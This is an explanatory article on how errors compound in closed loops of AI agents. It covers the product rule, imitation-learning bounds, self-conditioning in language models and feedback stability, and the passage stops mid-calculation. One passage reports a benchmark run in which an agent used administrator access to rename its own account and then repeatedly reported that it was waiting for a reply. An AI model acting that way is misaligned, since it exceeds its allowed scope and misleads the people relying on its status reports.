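# How errors compound when several AI agents act in a closed loop

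## What a closed loop of agents is, and what it means for errors to compound

An agent is a program that repeatedly observes a situation, chooses an action and carries it out, with some independence from the people who set it up. The program may be a fixed controller such as a car's cruise control, a policy learned from data, or a large language model with access to tools such as a browser or a database. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes the cycle of a language-model agent as planning, acting and observing, and notes that self-driving cars, chess engines and rule-based automation also run such a cycle.

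In their definition, a system is multi-agent if its agents can affect each other's actions or knowledge. They can do this by sending messages, editing the same file, or drawing on the same stock of goods. One agent's mistake then changes the situation in which another agent makes its next decision. The mistake sometimes dies out at that point and sometimes comes back larger.

### Two ordering agents and one warehouse

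Suppose a warehouse should hold 100 units of a part, and two ordering agents manage the stock. One belongs to the purchasing department, the other to a supplier who has promised to keep the shelves full. Both follow the same sensible rule: read the stock figure, order whatever is needed to reach 100 and send back any surplus. Neither has access to the other's orders. One morning the stock is at 80.

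1. The first agent reads the stock figure, 80.
2. It compares this with 100 and decides to order 20 units.
3. It places the order. The goods are on their way, but the stock figure still shows 80.
4. The second agent reads the same figure, comes to the same decision and orders another 20.
5. Both deliveries arrive. The shelves now hold 120 units, and this is the figure that each agent reads next time round.

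Either rule would have worked alone, but together they have turned a shortage into an equally large surplus. Whether the later swings fade or grow depends on how strongly each agent reacts. Gradient Institute's *New Report Analysing Multi-Agent Risks* makes the general point that a "collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents".

The warehouse is a closed loop, meaning that the results of one action influence the next. The loop runs through both agents, since each one's orders change what the other reads. A standing order for 20 units every Monday would be an open loop, because nothing checks the shelves before the order goes out. It would stay the same even if a lorry-load disappeared. The two agents would replace the missing goods because they respond to the stock figure, but if that figure were wrong, they would also respond to a loss that never happened.

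Many systems with several agents do not connect them in a closed loop. When Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026, some customer-facing systems were chains, in which a router agent passed each query once to a specialist agent, often with only one agent active at a time. Companies rarely connected agents to one another on purpose, except in coding tools, where an orchestrator (an agent that divides a task among other agents and combines their results) starts several workers in parallel. But the agents of different employees could already interact through shared documents, calendars and codebases. This is the same arrangement as in the warehouse, and it can arise without anyone designing it.

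### Fault, error and failure

In ordinary speech, a "mistake" can mean the cause of a problem, the problem itself or its consequence, but engineers of dependable computers use a separate term for each. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error, an error as the part of a system's state that may lead to a failure, and a failure as the event in which the system's service departs from correct service. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same scheme for language-model agents: a fault is a candidate cause, an error is a deviation in the state, and a failure is a violation of what the system was meant to do.

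Suppose a scanner in the warehouse skips a pallet, so the stock record shows 80 units when the shelves hold 100. The skipped pallet is the fault, and the incorrect count of 80 is the error. There is no failure yet, because customers still receive their parts. The failure may come weeks later, when surplus deliveries block the loading bay and an urgent shipment cannot leave.

Avižienis and colleagues call an error latent until it is detected, and they stress that many errors never cause a failure. The system may never use the incorrect part of its state, or a new value may overwrite it. If a night-time count replaces the 80 with 100 before either agent reads the record, the error causes no failure. If an agent reads the record first, the false figure leads to an unnecessary order. In their scheme, one component's failure is a fault for the next component that depends on it, so the sequence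 of fault, error and failure can begin again there.

The words "hypothesized" and "candidate" matter because engineers could reasonably disagree about the cause. One might blame the scanner, another the rule that trusts a single reading, and a third the lack of any connection between the two agents' orders.

Wang and colleagues describe a run, from a benchmark that simulates a software company, in which the errors came well before the failure. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. It was logged into the company chat as an administrator. It opened the user administration page, renamed its own account "Alex Turner", and sent its question to a different colleague. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied and the account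 still under the wrong name. Only two of the agent's 98 actions, the renaming and the misdirected message, changed anything outside it. Each turn after those two errors looked harmless on its own.

### The product rule and its two assumptions

The usual first estimate of a long task's chance of success multiplies the reliabilities of its steps. If each of N steps succeeds with probability p, and the task succeeds only when all of them do, the task succeeds with probability p^N. O'Reilly's *The Hidden Cost of Agentic Failure*, an article for practitioners, applies this rule to a chain of agents that are each 98% reliable and notes that systems engineers call it Lusser's law. Three agents all succeed 94.1% of the time, five 90.4%, and ten 81.7%. By the same calculation, the chance of success falls below one half at 35 steps and to about 13% at 100.

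*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) states the rule as a formal proposition. If each of N steps fails with probability ε, the probability of success is (1 − ε)^N, which is at most e^(−εN). For ten steps that each have a 2% chance of failure, the bound is e^(−0.2), again about 82%. The proposition assumes that steps fail independently and that the final answer is correct if and only if every step is correct, so it excludes cases where a later step corrects an earlier error.

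People often use this rule to explain why agents do badly, but it can fit almost any result if nobody has measured the accuracy of the steps. *Less Is More* (2026), a study of chatbots that answer questions about program code, found that a tool-using agent matched the correct result in 25.0% of cases, against 58.3% for an alternative design with the same model. The agent took 4.8 steps on average. The paper notes that even 90% accuracy per step would give only about 59% success overall, but acknowledges that the experiment did not isolate this explanation. The study did not measure accuracy per step, and assuming 75% would reproduce the 25% result almost exactly. The paper also reports agents that went round in exploratory loops or misread correct results from their tools, and a single accuracy figure per step doesn't describe either problem.

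Independence is the assumption that a closed loop most obviously breaks, but the effect is not the one most people would expect. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, explain the problem with a coin. An agent takes two steps, each of which succeeds half the time, so the product is one quarter. If both steps succeed whenever the same coin lands heads, the true chance that both succeed is one half. If the first succeeds on heads and the second on tails, it is zero. The figure for each single step is exactly right in both cases. A different product does hold whatever the dependence between steps:

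R = (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂) … (1 − λ_N)

Here R is the chance that every step succeeds, and λ_t is the chance that step t fails given that all earlier steps succeeded.

Errors that cause further errors do not reduce the chance of a flawless run, because the run already contains a mistake by the time they have any effect. Suppose an agent fails at 2% of steps while its history is clean and at 20% of steps once it has made a mistake (illustrative figures). Ten steps still come out flawless 82% of the time. The other 18% of runs contain 1.9 mistakes on average, compared with 1.1 if the failure rate had stayed at 2%. Someone who averaged step success over all runs would get about 96.5%, and raising that to the tenth power would predict about 70% flawless runs instead of the actual 82%.

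Lin and colleagues measured this in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. In both models they tested, a step was more likely to succeed when the steps before it had succeeded, and the simple product understated the chance of a clean run at every length beyond a few steps. In chains of questions and answers, where no environment responds to the agent, they found a link in only one of four conditions, and only barely. This evidence is thin, but it suggests that the loop with the environment is the stronger source of dependence.

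The other assumption fails when agents can repair their mistakes. An agent that sees a tool call fail and tries again may still finish the task, so the rule does not apply to it, as Lin and colleagues note. The O'Reilly article gives a simple correction. If a check catches and repairs a share v of the failed steps, the reliability of a step rises from p to p + (1 − p)v. With p at 98% and v at 90%, this gives 99.8%, and ten steps all succeed 98% of the time. The formula is optimistic because it assumes that every mistake the check catches is also repaired. The article's recommended checks test whether a message has the right fields, types and ranges, and a wrong but plausible number can pass all of them.

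Feedback can therefore repair errors, so that tasks succeed more often than p^N, or amplify them, so that failed runs go further wrong. Only amplification is compounding in the strict sense, where the total error grows because earlier errors make later ones larger or more likely. The product rule does not include compounding. Under it, the chance of at least one error rises with the number of steps, although no error makes another more likely. The rule also ignores the size of errors. A stock figure that is wrong by one unit and one that is wrong by a thousand both count as one failed step, although they would lead to very different orders.

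### Three routes from one decision to the next

An earlier decision can affect a later one only if something carries its effect forward. In the warehouse, this is the shared state of the world, such as the goods on a shelf. In other systems it may be a position on a road, a row in a database or the name on an account. Any agent that observes this state will react to it, even without information about who changed it. Changes to shared state are also the hardest to undo. For example, restoring the chat agent's memory to an earlier point would not have given the account its old name back.

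An agent's own memory can also carry errors. For a language model, this memory includes the text of the conversation so far, with its plans, notes and summaries. Wang and colleagues point out that an ordinary integrity check can confirm that a stored item is intact but not that it is true, a problem that older computing systems had to a lesser degree. For example, the chat agent's false record that it had asked Alex Turner stayed intact from turn to turn.

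The remaining route is the message from one agent to another, which can cause trouble even when every word is true. Reid and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a contractor asks a company chatbot to book a trip to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot passes an accurate request to a booking agent but leaves out the departure airport and the class of travel. The booking agent assumes the usual case, an executive flying from head office, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. If the request had been a form with an empty field for the airport, the agent could have stopped and asked.

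In practice, errors often travel by more than one of these routes. Wang and colleagues traced 95 failed runs of teams of language-model agents and sorted each system's state into six domains, including task knowledge, the environment, and the messages and shared records that agents use to coordinate. In 85 of the runs, the error crossed from one domain into at least one other. Commonly, a false assumption in one agent's working notes passed to another agent and ended in an action. Wang and colleagues used a language model to make these annotations and report no measure of agreement between human annotators, so the exact counts are somewhat uncertain. The sample also provides little evidence about how errors spread through the outside world, because in 92 of the runs no agent changed any shared or third-party system.

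The kind of system determines which routes are open. A cruise control keeps almost no memory and sends no messages; it affects the car behind only through the gap between them. A learned driving policy has to deal with the positions it steers the car into. Robots in a group may get in each other's way and may also exchange measurements or maps. Teams of language-model agents can use all three routes at once, mostly in free text. If a controller is fixed and there is a good model of the machine it controls, an engineer can often calculate in advance whether a small deviation will grow. Researchers have no equations of this kind for a team of language models, so they have to run the system many times and count what goes wrong.

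## How an agent's own mistakes change the situations it meets next

Even a single agent can compound its own errors, and the mathematics is clearest when the agent has learned by copying. In imitation learning, an expert performs a task many times, and a training program fits a policy (a rule for choosing actions) to the recordings. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, treats each moment as a separate example, such as a view of the road paired with how far the expert turned the wheel. Like most statistical learning, it assumes that the examples in training and the situations in use come from the same source. Driving breaks this assumption because every turn of the wheel affects the next view of the road.

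Expert drivers rarely leave their lane, so recordings of their driving contain few views from the roadside. If an agent trained on these recordings drifts onto the roadside, it has few relevant examples to guide it, and a bad choice there can take it further off the road. The agent's own mistake has caused a distribution shift, which is a difference between the situations in an agent's training and those it meets in use.

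### Why the cost can grow with the square of the task's length

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, calculated how much damage this can do. Suppose a task lasts T steps and each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1, for example 1 for each step spent off the road. Suppose also that, in the situations the expert visits, the learner's action differs from the expert's at a fraction ε of the steps on average. The learner's mistakes can add much more than Tε to the total penalty, which is roughly what they would add if each mistake affected only the step where it happened.

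1. Until its first mistake, the learner is in the same situations as the expert and pays the same cost.
2. The chance that the first mistake comes at step t is at most the learner's error rate at that step on the expert's situations. These rates average ε, so over the whole task they add up to Tε.
3. After the first mistake, ε no longer tells us anything about the learner's behaviour, because it describes only the expert's situations. In the worst case every remaining step costs 1, and there are at most T of them.
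4. The added cost is therefore at most Tε × T, or T²ε.

With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the bound is 10. If each mistake affected only one step, the estimate would be 0.1. The total would reach 10 only if all the errors fell on the first step, so that one run in ten went wrong immediately and stayed wrong for all 100 steps. If the errors are spread evenly, the same argument gives about 5. Doubling the task length doubles the one-step estimate but quadruples the bound.

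Some problems really do behave this badly. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts a sequence, using each output to predict the next. In training the program always receives the correct previous output, and it errs at rate ε. In use it receives its own previous output instead. The expected number of mistakes over T steps is then

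T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)) / (4ε) + 1/2

which comes to 4.7 for the numbers above. The formula describes a process in which one slip makes every later output wrong until another slip happens to reverse it. The program gets no worse at applying its rule. It keeps applying the same rule to a wrong input.

In many tasks a mistake does less damage because the agent can recover from it. Ross and colleagues prove a second bound, uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. On a wide, empty road the expert steers back within a few seconds, so u is small. If u is 3, the bound for the same numbers is 0.3. On a cliff road u can be as large as T, which makes the bound T²ε again. However, ε in this second bound is the error rate in the situations that the learner reaches, which can't be measured from recordings of the expert.

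### Collecting corrections where the learner goes

To address this problem, Ross and colleagues propose a training method called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. Like behaviour cloning, it begins by fitting a policy to expert demonstrations. The policy then drives, and the expert gives the correct action for each situation it reaches. The training program adds these examples to the earlier ones, fits a new policy to all of them and lets that policy drive. After several rounds, the examples include views from the verge, paired with the steering that leads back to the lane.

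The expert may also control the agent for part of the time in early rounds, since a poor first policy can lead the agent into situations that later policies will never meet. But Ross and colleagues report that the simplest version, in which the expert has control only in the first round, often works best. In their tests on a kart racing game and Super Mario Bros., DAgger did better than earlier methods.

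Their guarantee is that, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one policy in the series has an added cost of at most uTε′ plus a constant. Here ε′ is the average error of the best single policy, chosen with hindsight, over all the situations that came up in training. This removes the square when u is small, but it rests on several conditions:

- The expert has to be able to judge any situation the learner gets into, including ones the expert would never have caused.
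- The measure of error has to be strongly convex, roughly a bowl with a single lowest point. Neural networks do not generally satisfy this.
- The basic result assumes unlimited driving in each round. With a limited amount, the required number of rounds grows with the square of T.
- Some single policy has to do well across all the collected situations. Otherwise ε′ is large and the guarantee, though true, is of little use.

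The analysis also assumes the rest of the world stays fixed. If other learned drivers share the road and one of them changes, the corrections may no longer cover the situations that arise.

Even when the learner can question the expert throughout training, its worst-case cost grows with the square of the number of steps, T. Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021) explain in *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* that with S distinct situations and n demonstrations, this cost is of order ST²/n for any method. In the example behind this result, the learner has about an S/n chance at each step of meeting a situation in which it has never seen the expert act. It then has to guess, and it cannot recover from a wrong guess.

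Errors compound more slowly if the learner knows in advance how the world responds to each action, because it can then plan how to recover from a mistake. Rajaraman and colleagues show that the total error then grows with T^1.5 instead of T², where T is the number of steps. For 100 steps, that is 1,000 instead of 10,000, before multiplying by the other factors.

### The case that plain copying is enough

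*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024), by Foster and colleagues, is the main theoretical defence of behaviour cloning, despite the method's poor reputation. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, summarise its result as showing that longer tasks may not hurt performance if training minimises the log-loss. This penalty grows as the policy gives a lower probability to the expert's action, and it is also the usual penalty in training language models on text.

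This can be true without contradicting the T² bound, which holds the error rate ε fixed as T grows. Longer demonstrations also contain more examples, which can lower ε. If the expert follows the same rule at every step, 1,000 demonstrations of 200 steps contain twice as many examples of that rule as 1,000 demonstrations of 100 steps. If the error rate halves as a result, T²ε only doubles, and it doesn't grow as a share of the largest possible cost, T. Rajaraman and colleagues allow the expert to follow a different rule at each step, so in their setting a longer demonstration adds no examples for any one of the rules.

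Quadratic growth in error is therefore a worst case, and whether it occurs depends on how hard mistakes are to undo and how much the learner can reuse from one step to the next. Whether a particular robot's errors grow this way would have to be tested.

### Exponential growth when actions are continuous

Both the T² bound and the more favourable result of Foster and colleagues are useful only if the learner usually matches the expert's action exactly. That is a reasonable requirement for chess moves or words, but a steering angle is a real number, and a learner that turns the wheel by 3.701 degrees instead of 3.7 has not matched it. Simchowitz and colleagues give a simple case in which a learner gets within 1/n of the right value after n examples but is never exactly right. Its error is tiny when measured as a distance, but exact matching counts every action as a mistake, so the earlier bounds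 give no useful guarantee.

They then ask how large such tiny errors can grow under conditions that seem to favour the learner. The expert never acts at random, and it is smooth: small changes in the situation produce only small, gradual changes in its actions. The machine is stable, meaning that the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially, whether the expert controls the machine or nobody does. The learner sees n demonstrations but does not know how the machine responds to actions, and it can't practise or ask questions.

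Their main theorem covers what they call simple policies, which react smoothly to the current state, keep no memory of earlier ones, and add either no randomness or the same kind of randomness in every state. They show that on some problems, any simple policy's error in use is at least proportional to 1.05^T times the best achievable error on the expert's states, up to a ceiling, where T is the number of steps. The factor 1.05^T is about 130 after 100 steps and about 17,000 after 200. This bound applies however the policy is trained, including by reinforcement learning on the same recordings.

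A learner's small deviations from the demonstrated path can grow when the demonstrations fit two possible machines and it has to choose one response for both. The expert never left the path, so the recordings don't show which machine it is. In one numerical case, the learner copies the expert correctly on the path, and a is the strength of its response to a small deviation. Each step multiplies the deviation by 1.5 + a on one machine and by a − 0.875 on the other. The deviation fades only if the multiplier is between −1 and 1, which requires a to be between −2.5 and −0.5 for the first machine and between −0.125 and 1.875 for the second. No value satisfies both. The best compromise, a = −0.3125, enlarges the deviation by a factor of 1.1875 per step on either machine, or about 31 times in 20 steps.

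Leaving the controls alone would be safe on both machines, but it would not copy the expert. Simchowitz and colleagues confirmed this oddity in simulation, where behaviour cloning performed worse and worse in use while its score on held-out expert data kept improving. Random control inputs caused larger errors at first, but these errors did not accumulate, and random inputs eventually outperformed every learned policy.

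If the machine is unstable without control, like a broomstick balanced on a hand, and its state has enough dimensions, the worst-case error grows with 2^T, again up to a ceiling. This holds for every kind of policy and every method that learns from recordings alone.

For stable machines, several methods can avoid this problem, most by dropping one of the conditions on simple policies. A policy can react abruptly, keep a memory, or vary its randomness with the state. Diffusion policies, which produce an action by refining random noise in several rounds, vary their randomness this way, and they did better than ordinary behaviour cloning in the simulations. Results improved further with action chunking, in which the policy chooses several actions at once, here four or eight, and carries them out in open loop before observing the state again. Simchowitz and colleagues attribute the benefit to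 the machine's stability, which damps deviations while the policy is not reacting to them.

Plain behaviour cloning also avoids exponential error growth if the demonstrations spread widely enough around the path, for instance because the expert's actions vary somewhat at random. Knowing how the machine responds can prevent such growth too, at least in principle, because the learner can then rule out policies that destabilise the machine. These theorems concern the worst cases in a family of problems that the researchers designed for the purpose. They show that errors can grow exponentially in an apparently harmless system, but not how often this happens with real robots.

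### A test with robot arms

Action chunking, in which a policy carries out several predicted actions before observing the scene again, is common in robotics. A standard explanation for why it works is that it limits compounding errors, because a policy that observes less often has fewer occasions to react to its own mistakes. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation with diffusion policies in a simulated task in which a robot picks up a table leg and screws it into a table top. Each policy received the two latest camera frames and predicted 15 actions. The experiment varied how many of these the policy carried out before observing again, from 1 to 15.

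With human demonstrations, policies worked best when they executed an intermediate number of actions in each open-loop sequence. To test whether long sequences help mainly by limiting compounding, Zeng and colleagues used a variant of DAgger on policies trained from 200 demonstrations by scripted experts. They let each policy run, marked where a failed attempt went wrong, reset the simulation to that point and had the expert finish the job. They added 40 such corrections in each of three rounds. If limiting compounding is the main benefit of long sequences, these corrections should have moved the best length towards a single action.

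The best sequence length hardly changed. It became slightly shorter for the scripted expert whose next action depended only on what the policy could also see. It did not change noticeably for the other expert, which also paused and repeated movements according to a hidden plan. The corrections repaired missed insertions and faulty screwing, but they did not stop policies from repeatedly lining up the leg without ever inserting it.

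Zeng and colleagues conclude that the main problem was memory. A person who pauses before inserting a leg knows roughly how long they have paused, but a policy with only two frames of history has no record of this and may pause forever. Committing to a long sequence of actions gets it past the pause. When they gave policies a longer history and 1,000 demonstrations, the best ones carried out fewer than four actions at a time and succeeded in 93.2% of attempts, compared with 90.6% for the best policy with two frames.

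Compounding did matter when data was scarce. With only 100 demonstrations, even the policy that copied the fully visible expert did best with four actions at a time. Beyond 200 demonstrations, extra data made little difference. The researchers tested the corrections on only one task, and they acknowledge that an earlier result by Zhang and colleagues points the other way. Still, the experiment is a reason not to assume that compounding is the main cause when a robot fails after a long series of small missteps, since another cause mattered more here.

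### Language models that read their own mistakes

A longer history helped the robots, but a language model's history can do harm because it contains the model's earlier answers, both right and wrong.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) studied this with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a dictionary in which common five-letter words stand for whole numbers from −99 to 99. Each turn, it receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The first experiments used seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15 even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no mistakes.

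That figure alone does not demonstrate compounding. By the product rule, a constant accuracy of 95.5% per turn would also reduce the chance of 15 flawless turns to one half. Sinha and colleagues therefore scored each turn separately, counting it as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. Accuracy per turn still fell as the runs went on.

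A model's accuracy may fall over many turns because its input grows, since models tend to do worse on longer inputs, or because mistakes in the history lead to new ones. To separate the two effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones in the same format, chose what fraction would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even after a history without errors, accuracy was lower than at the start, which is the effect of length. It fell further as the fraction of planted errors rose. The researchers call a model's tendency to make more mistakes after seeing its own mistakes self-conditioning.

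The running-sum experiment is stronger evidence than the link Lin and colleagues found between successive steps in ALFWorld, which could also arise because some runs are harder throughout. In the running-sum experiment, the researchers chose which past answers were wrong, so the difficulty of the run cannot explain the result.

Larger models overcame the effect of length but not self-conditioning. Models with over 200 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a clean history, but their accuracy fell as the number of planted errors rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because larger models are better at picking up a pattern from their context and continuing it, a useful ability that also makes them more likely to continue a pattern of wrong totals.

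The accuracy of the Qwen3 "thinking" models, which developers train to reason at length before they answer, stayed level at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. The experiment does not show why. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning rewards these models for correct results instead of likely continuations. Another is that the software removes their earlier reasoning from the history, so they approach each turn afresh. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not stop earlier errors from lowering their accuracy.

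Thinking also let models do far more within a single turn, where there are no earlier answers to copy from. With at least 80% accuracy, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers in one turn and Claude 4 Sonnet 432. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could add no more than six. These models are from 2025, so the contrast matters more than the exact figures.

Sinha and colleagues had less success when they told models to check their previous total at every turn and recalculate it if necessary. The Gemma3 models improved in the early turns, but the checks used up the available context and accuracy later collapsed more sharply. The Qwen3 thinking models barely improved, and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the check itself. Letting Gemma3-12B see only its most recent turns worked better. It kept going for longer, and the smaller the window, the better it did. But a running total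 suits a short window unusually well, because the model needs only the latest total and the next word. In the chat run that Wang and colleagues traced, a short window might have removed the task instructions along with the false claim about Alex Turner.

Sinha and colleagues also looked for the effect in more realistic tasks. They read failed runs that other researchers had annotated and judged that something similar to self-conditioning occurred in roughly 20% of the failures in GAIA (questions for general assistants), 33% in WebShop (online shopping) and 48% in ALFWorld. These estimates are rough because the team searched for runs in which an agent kept repeating earlier mistakes, and an agent may repeat itself for other reasons, as the robots did.

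### A planted error that stays the same size

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) followed up with a task that separates different kinds of mistake. Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, processes a ledger of 400 records. For each record, it numbers the line, copies a code, adds two integers and checks whether the code has appeared before. The model's answers are added to its history, as in normal use.

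When nothing was added to the ledger, the line counter made no errors for 8,000 steps on each of two computers. Recognition of repeated codes got worse, with the error rate rising from 0.0019 per step in the first half to 0.011 in the second. Self-conditioning is one possible cause, but the rate also rose when Serval counted only steps with no earlier mistake of any kind. That comparison rests on a handful of errors, but it suggests that an agent can get worse over a long run for reasons other than its own mistakes.

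At about step 100, Serval then replaced the counter in the model's latest answer with a value 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the false value and never returned to the true one. When a reminder of the correct count preceded every later message, the model returned to the true count within two steps in all 20 runs.

This effect differs from self-conditioning because the model kept adding 1 correctly, so it made no new mistakes by the scoring method of Sinha and colleagues. The error stayed at exactly 10, as in Kääriäinen's sequence example, where a correct rule keeps being applied to a wrong input. An error that only persists does not compound in the strict sense, but in a stock record it could still cause a wrong order every day.

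Mistakes also appeared when Serval planted nothing false. He placed a block of irrelevant text before each record, and the counter failed in 20 of 20 runs on both computers. A list of the codes already seen had the same effect, though it should have helped. Retrieval tools, memory tools and messages from other agents routinely add text to a model's input in this way. In a final experiment, Serval kept the irrelevant block and tried different remedies over 200 steps.

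| Text before each record | Runs with a counter error | Lines with a wrong counter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Irrelevant block only | 15 of 20 | 37% |
| Block, then the correct count every time | 0 of 20 | 0% |
| Block, then neutral text of the same length | 19 of 20 | 43% |
| Block, then the correct count once, after the first error | 15 of 20 | 21% |

The single reminder was unreliable. Of the 15 runs that needed it, eight returned to the true count for at least five steps, and four of those later went wrong again. The repeated reminder worked every time, but the experimenter supplied the correct count, and a deployed system would need its own reliable source for it. Serval ran these reminder experiments only on Qwen3-8B, using an artificial task and a trivial counter. He warns against extending the result to harder arithmetic.

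### How far the comparison with imitation learning goes

The robot driver and the language model both receive their own earlier outputs as inputs, but training on other people's examples gives them little practice with inputs that contain their own mistakes. Researchers noticed this problem in text generation long ago and called it exposure bias. They proposed reinforcement learning as a remedy because it trains a model on sequences the model produced itself. DAgger similarly trains a learner on corrections collected in the situations the learner reaches. If reinforcement learning is what protects thinking models from self-conditioning, it works for much the same reason as DAgger.

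A mistake creates a different difficulty in each case, however. A car on the roadside verge faces a new problem, and its policy may have no example of the right response. In the running-sum task, the next step is no harder after a wrong total than after a right one, because the model can still see the dictionary and the next word, but its history now includes an example of a mistake. This may be why making the model larger did not help, even though larger models coped better with long inputs.

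The theorems do not carry over to language models either. The exponential results concern continuous actions, but a language model chooses from a finite list of tokens. The more favourable result about log-loss concerns a learner that copies one expert, whereas a language model learns from text by many writers, some of whom make mistakes. A model that continues a column of wrong totals with another wrong total might even be imitating such text well. Nobody has derived a counterpart of T²ε for the running sum, let alone for an agent that uses tools. The experiments show that accuracy falls as errors accumulate in the history, but they do not establish a general law for how fast it falls.

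A language model's mistakes are also easier to repair than those of the car's policy. An engineer can cut the model's history, correct a number in it or start a new conversation, while the car's policy has to drive back from wherever it has taken the car. If an agent writes to databases and sends orders, an engineer can still correct its context easily, but correcting the orders it has already sent is harder.

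## How agents that are each sound can make a shared system unstable

Several agents can drive a system further and further from its target even if each follows a rule that works well alone, reads its instruments correctly and makes no arithmetic errors. Control engineers, who design systems such as autopilots and thermostats, have long studied this problem.

Suppose the warehouse with two ordering agents has grown and should now hold 1,000 units, but holds 1,100. Each morning, each agent now corrects only 60% of the deviation by ordering parts or sending them back, and the goods move the same day. One agent alone would reduce the surplus from 100 units to 40, then to 16 and 6.4. Two agents together send back 120 units on the first day, which leaves a shortage of 20. The next day they turn this into a surplus of 4, and then into a shortage of 0.8. The stock overshoots its target every day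 but settles faster than with one agent.

### Loop gain and the small-gain condition

Each trip around a feedback loop multiplies a small deviation by a factor called the loop gain. In this warehouse, the loop gain is 0.4 with one agent and −0.2 with two. The minus sign means that a surplus becomes a shortage, or the reverse. A deviation fades if the loop gain is between −1 and 1. In the original warehouse, each agent corrected the whole deviation, so the loop gain was −1. A shortage of 20 would become a surplus of 20, then a shortage of 20 again, indefinitely.

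If the agents together correct k times the deviation, the loop gain is 1 − k, and the stock settles when k is between 0 and 2. Three agents that each correct 60% of the deviation bring k to 1.8, so the stock still settles. A fourth raises k to 2.4, and the swings grow by 40% a day.

A similar test works when each agent manages its own stock but also reacts to the other's. The gain of each part is then the largest factor by which it can amplify a signal. Under the small-gain condition, the loop is stable if both parts are stable alone and the product of their gains, g, is below 1. A disturbance of size 1 comes back with a size of at most g after one round and at most g² after two. The original disturbance and all its returns add up to at most 1/(1 − g), which is 2 when g is 0.5 and 10 when g is 0.9. When g is 1 or more, this limit no longer exists, and the condition doesn't guarantee stability.

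For example, two warehouses, North and South, might each have an agent that removes half of its own site's surplus every day. Each agent also treats a surplus at the other site as a sign that demand is about to rise, and orders 0.6 units a day for every surplus unit there. If South had a constant surplus of 100, North's would level off at 120, where its agent removes 60 units a day and orders 60. Each site's gain is therefore 1.2, and the product of the two gains is 1.44. If both sites start with a surplus of 100, both have 110 the next day and 121 the day after. If the agents ordered only 0.4 units per surplus unit, the product would be 0.64 and the surpluses would shrink toward zero.

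A stable system can also fail the condition, because the condition ignores whether the echoes reinforce or cancel each other. If the agent at South instead removes 0.6 units for every surplus unit at North, the gains are as large as before, but the deviations now shrink by about 22% a day on average.

This test suits a ring, where an effect returns to where it started. For a line of vehicles, engineers instead check for string stability, meaning that a disturbance shrinks as it passes from one vehicle to the next.

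### The matrix form

For an exact answer, engineers write all the deviations as a list, x, and describe one step of the system with a table of numbers, the matrix A:

x(t+1) = Ax(t)

For North and South, the rows of A are (0.5, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.5). The first row means that North's surplus tomorrow is half its own surplus today plus 0.6 times South's.

The matrix multiplies some combinations of deviations by a fixed number, called an eigenvalue, without changing their proportions. Equal surpluses at both sites grow by a factor of 1.1 a day, so one eigenvalue is 1.1. A surplus at one site and an equal shortage at the other change sign and shrink to a tenth each day, so the other eigenvalue is −0.1. The spectral radius is the largest magnitude among the eigenvalues, here 1.1. Deviations die out from every starting point only if the spectral radius is below 1.

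If only North starts with a surplus of 100, the two sites have surpluses of 50 and 60 the next day, then 61 and 60. The difference between the sites almost disappears within two days because it is the combination that fades. After that, both surpluses grow by about 10% a day. You can't see this growth by looking at either agent's rule alone, because each agent's effect on its own stock is only 0.5. The growth comes from the two entries that describe how the sites affect each other.

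The matrix describes a linear system, in which doubling a deviation doubles the response. Real warehouses run out of shelf space or stock, so the growth eventually stops.

### What one day of delay does

If the stock figure in the single-warehouse example is always a day old, each agent still corrects 60% of the deviation it sees, but that deviation is yesterday's. If the surplus has been 100 for two days, the deviations develop as follows.

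| Agents and stock figure | Day 0 | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One agent, current figure | 100 | 40 | 16 | 6.4 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| Two agents, current figure | 100 | −20 | 4 | −0.8 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| One agent, day-old figure | 100 | 40 | −20 | −44 | −32 | −5.6 |
| Two agents, day-old figure | 100 | −20 | −140 | −116 | 52 | 191 |

With day-old figures, one agent overshoots but eventually settles, while two agents do not settle. On the second morning the warehouse is already 20 units short, but both agents still see the previous day's surplus of 100 and together send back another 120 units. The swings then double in size roughly every eight days.

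The limit follows from a short calculation. With a total correction of k and one day of delay, the deviation obeys

x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t−1)

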